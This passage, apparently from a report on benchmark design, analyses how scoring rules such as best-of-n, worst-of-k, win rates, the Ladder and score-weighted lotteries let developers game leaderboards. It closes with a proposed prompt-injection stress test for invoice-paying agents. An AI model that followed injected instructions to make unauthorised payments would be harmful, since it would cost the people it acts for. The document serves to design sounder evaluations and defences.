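Worst-of-$k$ becomes harsher as $k$ grows, so comparing scores with different values of $k$ can make a more reliable system look worse. Suppose one system fails on 1% of attempts and its developer reports worst-of-10, while another fails on 0.2% and its developer reports worst-of-100. If attempts are independent, the first developer would report failures in about 10% of tests and the second in about 18%, even though the second system fails one-fifth as often per attempt.

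The law gives developers much freedom in how they test their models. El Filali and Bedar point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to use standardised, up-to-date evaluation methods but gives little detail about them. In the United States, the main risk-management framework calls for documented tests and metrics but doesn't define how much testing is enough.

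Developers can avoid an arbitrary choice of $k$ by publishing the whole curve, from one attempt to the largest number they tested. The pass@k formula, with harms counted as successes, can estimate every point on the curve from a single set of attempts. A curve that flattens early shows that the failures are concentrated in a few situations, whereas one that keeps rising means that a persistent attacker or a heavy user is more likely to cause a failure.

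Customers can then read the curve at the point that matches their use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain part, as it is when estimating the best of many training runs, and the curve cannot safely extend beyond the number of attempts made. Showing that failures are very rare takes a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts with no failures.

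## Comparing the rules and the proposed repairs

A safety score that counts any failure penalises the erratic systems that a best-of-n score favours. The cases also differ in who decides the number of results and whether outsiders can see the uncounted ones.

| Case | What someone selects | Who chooses n | Are the failures visible? | Documented response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds, incubation | Which private funds to open | The fund company | Rarely, in regulatory filings | Selecting results |
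| Mutual funds, annual ranking | How risky a portfolio to hold | Nobody, as each fund has one record | Yes | Adding spread, though studies disagree |
| Chatbot Arena | A model variant | The developer | No | Selecting results, and building a model to suit voters |
| Random seeds | A training run | The researcher | Seldom | Selecting results |
| SWE-bench Verified | Possibly a complete run | The developer | No | None, though the possible gain is known |
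| pass@k | A successful attempt at each task | Usually the tester | Partly, if pass@1 appears too | Changing what is built |
| MLPerf Training | The runs between the fastest and slowest | The organiser | Yes, except for withdrawn entries | None |
| Safety tests | Any harmful attempt | Usually the developer | Only if the developer reports them | None |

The clearest evidence of selection comes from cases where the developer chose the number of runs (n) and kept the failures private. "None" in the last column is weak evidence of good behaviour, because outsiders can rarely count private runs.

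### What each rule pays for

Suppose a developer can carry out only one of two projects. The first raises its system's average score by 1 point, and the second raises the spread by 2 points without changing the average. If results follow a bell curve, the earlier formulas give the change in the expected score under each rule.

| Rule | Average up by 1 | Spread up by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.0 | 0 |
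| Best-of-5 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Drop-worst, 5 results | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Drop both ends, 5 results | +1.0 | 0 |
| Worst-of-5 | +1.0 | −2.3 |

Of the rules compared, only best-of-5 makes the second project the better choice. Best-of-2 would also do so, because the extra spread adds 1.1 points under that rule. Drop-worst with two results is the same as best-of-2, but with three results the extra spread adds only 0.8 points, so the first project is better.

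A leaderboard's stated scoring rule may not be the one developers face in practice. A developer that submits the best of five private runs to SWE-bench Verified is effectively scored under best-of-5, even though the leaderboard counts a single run. An organiser who wants the incentives that mean scoring creates therefore has to control how many runs developers make, as well as average the results.

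### Why ranking by the mean still rewards risk

Scoring by the mean removes the gain in expected score from extra spread, but a developer may care more about finishing first. Suppose a leaderboard averages five runs, and an agent whose scores have a spread of 1 point trails a fixed top score by 3 points on average. Raising its average by 1 point would give it about four chances in a million of taking the lead, while raising its spread to 3 points would give it a 1.3% chance. The larger spread gives it the better chance whenever it trails by more than 1.5 points.

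Averaging scores over 100 runs would make a lucky win practically impossible, but only if the luck comes from variation between runs of the same finished system. Averaging does not remove the gamble a developer takes by using an untested training method that may produce a much better or much worse model, because every run tests the same resulting model. Organisers also have less reason to prevent this gamble, since customers benefit if it succeeds.

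The same problem arises in forecasting contests, even when forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) discusses scoring rules with this property. One such rule gives $1-(y-x)^2$, where $y$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival reports 90%. By her own estimate, reporting 80% gives her a 20% chance of beating him, because she scores higher only if the event does not happen. Reporting 95% raises that chance to 80%, because she then scores higher if it does happen.

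At least one winner has described doing something like this. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Combining scores from different tasks

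Most benchmarks also combine scores across tasks, and how they do so affects which abilities a developer works on. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, so training a model on a task's test data is like bribing a voter. For each model, they calculate how many tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming a perfect score on those tasks and no change on the others.

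The comparison covers four rules on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Pairwise majority requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
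|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A simplified example shows why win rates are harder to raise than average scores. Suppose a mid-ranked model scores 60% on every task and the leader scores 70%. Perfecting a task adds 40 points to the model's score on that task, so its developer can close the 10-point gap in average score by perfecting a quarter of the tasks. But if the model beats half its rivals on each task and the leader beats 90%, the gap in win rate is 40 points, and perfecting a task adds only 50 points to the model's win rate on that task. The developer then has to perfect about four-fifths of the tasks.

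Organisers should worry more about models near the top than about the median model, which starts far from first place. The scoring rules differ less on this measure. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the average, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks needed is computationally hard in general under mean win rate. That offers little protection in practice, since they solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software.

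As with Arena's ranking, a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. In the Arena data that Fleisig and colleagues studied, adding or removing a single model could raise 42% of the others by at least one place. Stanford's HELM project began with mean win rate but used the average score for a new benchmark in 2025, partly for this reason. Under pairwise majority, the comparison between any two models doesn't depend on the others, but the results can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

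### Specialists and generalists

Win rates can also discourage developers from building specialised models. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models users who choose between systems for each task and usually pick the better one. In one example, an existing model gives users 5 units of value on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 units to divide between the same tasks. The first column of figures below comes from the paper, and the other two follow from the same assumptions.

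| New model's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Average win rate × value | Average value users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A developer who wants the highest win rate builds the generalist. Users would get more from the specialist, because they could use it for one task and keep the old model for the other. Donahue and Raghavan propose ranking models by weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance of being chosen by the value of the answer. Under that rule, the developer builds the specialist.

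The change requires users to rate answers as well as choose between them, perhaps with one to five stars, and people may use such scales differently. Weighted win rate also rewards variable answers. Against a rival whose answers are worth 5, a model whose answers are always worth 5 scores 2.5, while one whose answers are worth 3 or 7 with equal probability scores about 3.3. That reward is reasonable where users see both answers and can tell which is better, but not where they have to accept whatever the model does.

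In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for this kind of convergence in Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. In their model, developers with similar methods end up with similar strengths, while those with different advantages may specialise. The ratings showed little sign of one common profile. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics. But developers did improve more in categories where they were further behind. An extra 10 points of deficit predicted 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next leading model, and measurement noise explained only a small part of this.

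Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in overall score between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused this. When gaps are narrower, the same amount of luck can move a model further up the ranking.

### Training everyone for the test

Developers can also train for a benchmark's type of question without using its actual answers. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) shows why this competition may never settle. Suppose the second-ranked developer can overtake the leader with a week of such training, and first place is worth more than that week. If neither trains, the second developer gains by starting. The leader then gains by training enough to stay ahead, which makes the second developer's work pointless. Once the second developer stops, the leader has no reason to continue, and the cycle can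 begin again. The paper proves that no stable outcome exists whenever the reward for moving up one place is worth more than the effort of overtaking the model above.

Chen and colleagues propose tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's type of question before testing it. Further training then brings little improvement. They compared five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. They estimated that 18 extra training steps would be enough to change the ranking without the organiser's training, but that it would take at least 384,668 after the organiser had trained every model for 3,000 steps.

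The second figure is an extrapolation from curves fitted to only 3,000 steps, so its size is very uncertain. The models also differed widely in ability, and closely matched models would be easier to reorder. Tune-before-test requires the organiser to pay for training and to have training access to each model, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. It also partly measures how well a model adapts to new training, so a developer could focus on improving that instead. A customer who plans to use a model without further training may learn less from such a score.

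### The Ladder and limits on final entries

In a Kaggle contest, participants submit predictions and the organiser keeps the answers hidden. Part of the test data determines the public scores during the contest, and the rest determines the final ranking. The public scores can mislead even when no participant sees an answer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined entry would score about 61% on the public leaderboard but be right only half the time on new questions.

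The Ladder prevents most of this by showing a participant a new score only if the submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the Ladder's error stayed within what the luckiest random submission would gain, or about 2.6 points in this example. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under ordinary public scores, but only with the cube root of that number's logarithm under the Ladder.

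The Ladder's drawback is that participants get no credit for small improvements until they add up to more than the margin. That seemed to matter little when Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, because the rankings hardly changed. However, participants had not overfitted much in that contest, so the rerun does not show how much the Ladder would help in practice.

A participant can evade the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with the scores at every rank instead of with the participant's own record, which makes extra accounts less useful. The Ladder also does not eliminate luck. The version that sets its own margin uses one standard error, so a resubmission no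 better than the last would clear it about 16% of the time. The Ladder has no effect on benchmarks with public tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, because developers can score their own systems.

Organisers can also limit how many entries count and require participants to name them before seeing the final scores. If a team has 50 equally good candidates, picking the one with the highest final score would raise its result by 2.2 standard deviations through luck alone. Naming two in advance cuts this to 0.56, and naming one cuts it to zero. The team can still use its own data to find a candidate that really is better.

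This limit requires hidden test data that the organiser replaces each round, and it gives developers less information for improving their systems. Developers can also get around it by using multiple accounts. Even a limit of two entries allows some hedging. In the basketball contest, which had that limit, a participant could use one entry to predict a certain win for one team and the other to predict a certain win for its opponent. Limiting entries also does not discourage the strategy Landgraf described.

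### Public registers and equal budgets

A public register would list every attempt before it starts and record the outcome afterwards. If a developer registered 20 runs, readers could see all 20 scores and use the average. However, a register can also reveal unreleased products and embarrassing failures. An organiser could delay publication until the product's release, or for six months if the developer never releases it. Even then, fear of a bad record might discourage some useful testing.

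A register is complete only if developers cannot test elsewhere, so the organiser has to keep the tests and run them, as Arena does with its votes. Developers could also register slightly different versions as separate products, so the register should show the total for each developer. Even a complete register leaves developers with an incentive to enter extra copies. You-Rank-We-Rank, the method Hays and colleagues proposed, is designed to remove that incentive.

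Comparing systems at equal cost limits another advantage, the ability to buy more attempts. Suppose one agent costs $1 per attempt and solves 60% of tasks, while another costs 10 cents per attempt and has a 30% chance of solving a task each time. With $1 per task and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the cheaper agent can try ten times and solve 97%. Without a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, it still solves about 30%. The rules for an equal-cost score therefore have to specify both the spending limit and who picks the answer.

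Equal budgets make it easier to compare small companies' results with those of large companies, but organisers have to keep up with price changes. A company could temporarily set a low price for its model, or move costs into training, which a per-task budget does not cover. Organisers can reduce the first problem by using the price ordinary customers pay and retesting after a price rise.

### Prize lotteries weighted by score

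All of these measures leave in place the rule that the highest score wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always give forecasters a strict reason to report their true beliefs. They therefore propose a lottery in which a higher score buys a better chance of the prize. With $n$ entries and scores $R_i$ between 0 and 1, entry $i$ wins with probability

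$$P_i=\frac{1}{n}\left(1+R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right).$$

The chances of winning add up to 1, and each entry's chance rises linearly with its own score. Making a score more variable without changing its average therefore doesn't change the entry's overall chance of winning. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes the chance is 80% would expect to win 50.5% of the time if she reported 80%, and 49.4% if she reported 95%.

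Those figures also show a drawback, which is that the prize depends mostly on luck. If one entry scores 80% and nine others score 70%, the best entry would win only 11% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues have a second version for contests with many events, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If each task counts as an event and two agents solve 80% and 70% of 500 tasks, the better agent would win about 99% of the time. With a lead of only 1 percentage point, it would win about 59% of the time.

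The second version is strategy-proof only if knowing the outcome of one event wouldn't help a forecaster predict the others. AI benchmarks probably don't meet this condition, since a new training method may improve or damage results on hundreds of tasks at once. A developer could therefore still gain by gambling on such a method.

Extra entries are an even more serious weakness. If a developer submitted ten agents that each scored 50%, against nine rivals that each scored 70%, the single lottery would give that developer the prize 47% of the time. An organiser would have to strictly limit each developer to one entry. A lottery also suits money better than publicity, because customers would have no reason to buy the product that won the draw. Dividing the reward among more places, which Nutz and Zhang showed reduces gambling, is easier to explain to customers.

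### A specification for comparing coding agents

Suppose companies want to choose a bug-fixing agent, and a programmer will review one patch per bug. An organiser could use the following rules.

| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 hidden tasks from at least 50 projects, replaced each round | Buyers need fixes for code the agent has not seen, and developers cannot rerun hidden tests privately |
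| Entries | One per developer, named in advance and identical to the product on sale | Buyers cannot use a withheld variant |
| Attempts | One submitted patch per task, which the agent may choose from several of its own | The programmer reviews only one patch |
| Budget | $2 per task at public prices, including failed attempts | Buyers pay for the failures too |
| Runs | Five complete runs by the organiser, with crashes counted as unsolved tasks | Buyers will get ordinary runs, including bad ones |
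| Combining tasks | The average share solved, plus separate scores for each kind of bug | Each fix has value, and some buyers need a specialist |
| Withdrawal | None after the first run starts | Buyers should see poor results as well as good ones |
| Display | Tiers, with each agent's spread beside its score | Small leads should not decide a purchase |

Averaging five runs reduces the advantage of being volatile, though it does not make close comparisons reliable. The volatile system from the first example beats the steady one 31% of the time in a single run, and 14% of the time when the organiser averages five.

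The number of tasks also limits how small a lead can be and still be significant. If neighbouring agents disagree as often as they do near the top of SWE-bench Verified, a lead from single runs on 1,000 tasks would have to exceed about 2.2 percentage points to be significant. Averaging five runs would lower that threshold somewhat. An organiser could use a method such as RULER to set the tiers.

The specification uses the average even though it was the easiest rule to manipulate on MMLU. Hidden tasks prevent developers from training on the answers, and a developer's average does not change when a rival enters or leaves. Developers could still train on similar bugs, but buyers would benefit from that if the tasks resemble the buyers' work. A developer could also enter another agent through a partner company, so the organiser would have to treat agents with the same owner or nearly the same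 design as one entry.

### A specification for agents that make payments

Suppose a bank wants an agent that reads messages and pays invoices. The messages may contain prompt injections, and one unauthorised payment may cost more than the agent saves. The bank expects its monitoring system to block an attacker after about 100 attempts.

The organiser prepares 300 hidden scenarios, 100 each for emails, web pages and attached documents, and lets its testers attack each scenario 100 times, a number based on the bank's own exposure. Under this worst-of-100 rule, a scenario counts as a failure if any attempt causes an unauthorised payment. The organiser also publishes the results after 1, 10 and 50 attempts for customers who can block attackers sooner.

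The score is the failure rate for the weakest of the three routes, because an attacker can choose among them. Suppose one agent fails in 1% of email scenarios, 1% of web scenarios and 10% of document scenarios, while another fails in 5% of each. The first has the lower average, 4% against 5%, but the second is safer for this bank. Using the highest of three noisy rates makes an agent look slightly worse than it is. If the true rate is 5% on every route, the expected score is nearly 7%. For a payment system, overstating the failure rate is easier to accept than understating it.

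An agent with no failures in the 100 scenarios for one route could still have a true failure rate of up to 3% on similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. The 30,000 attempts do not show that the rate is below one in 10,000, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

The agent must also complete at least 90% of 500 legitimate payment requests, which rules out a system that stays safe by refusing to work. This minimum is not part of the score, so a developer cannot make up for an unauthorised payment by completing more requests.

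The organiser hires the testers and gives them the same time, tools and information for every agent. Developers can practise on a separate public set of attacks, since the bank wants them to find and fix weaknesses before the official test. An agent with a 25% chance of meeting the bank's limit in one test would have a 76% chance of meeting it at least once in five. The organiser therefore uses new scenarios for each submission and keeps every earlier result on display, so that customers can see when a developer has resubmitted an agent until it passed.

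The table groups agents by whether they meet a chosen limit, such as a 3% failure rate, without naming a winner. A bank needs to know which agents are safe enough to consider, and a prize for first place would encourage developers to compete over differences too small to measure with 100 scenarios per route. A developer just short of the limit still has a reason to gamble on a more erratic version, but under worst-of-100 scoring the gamble is unlikely to succeed if the extra variation produces even occasional unauthorised payments.
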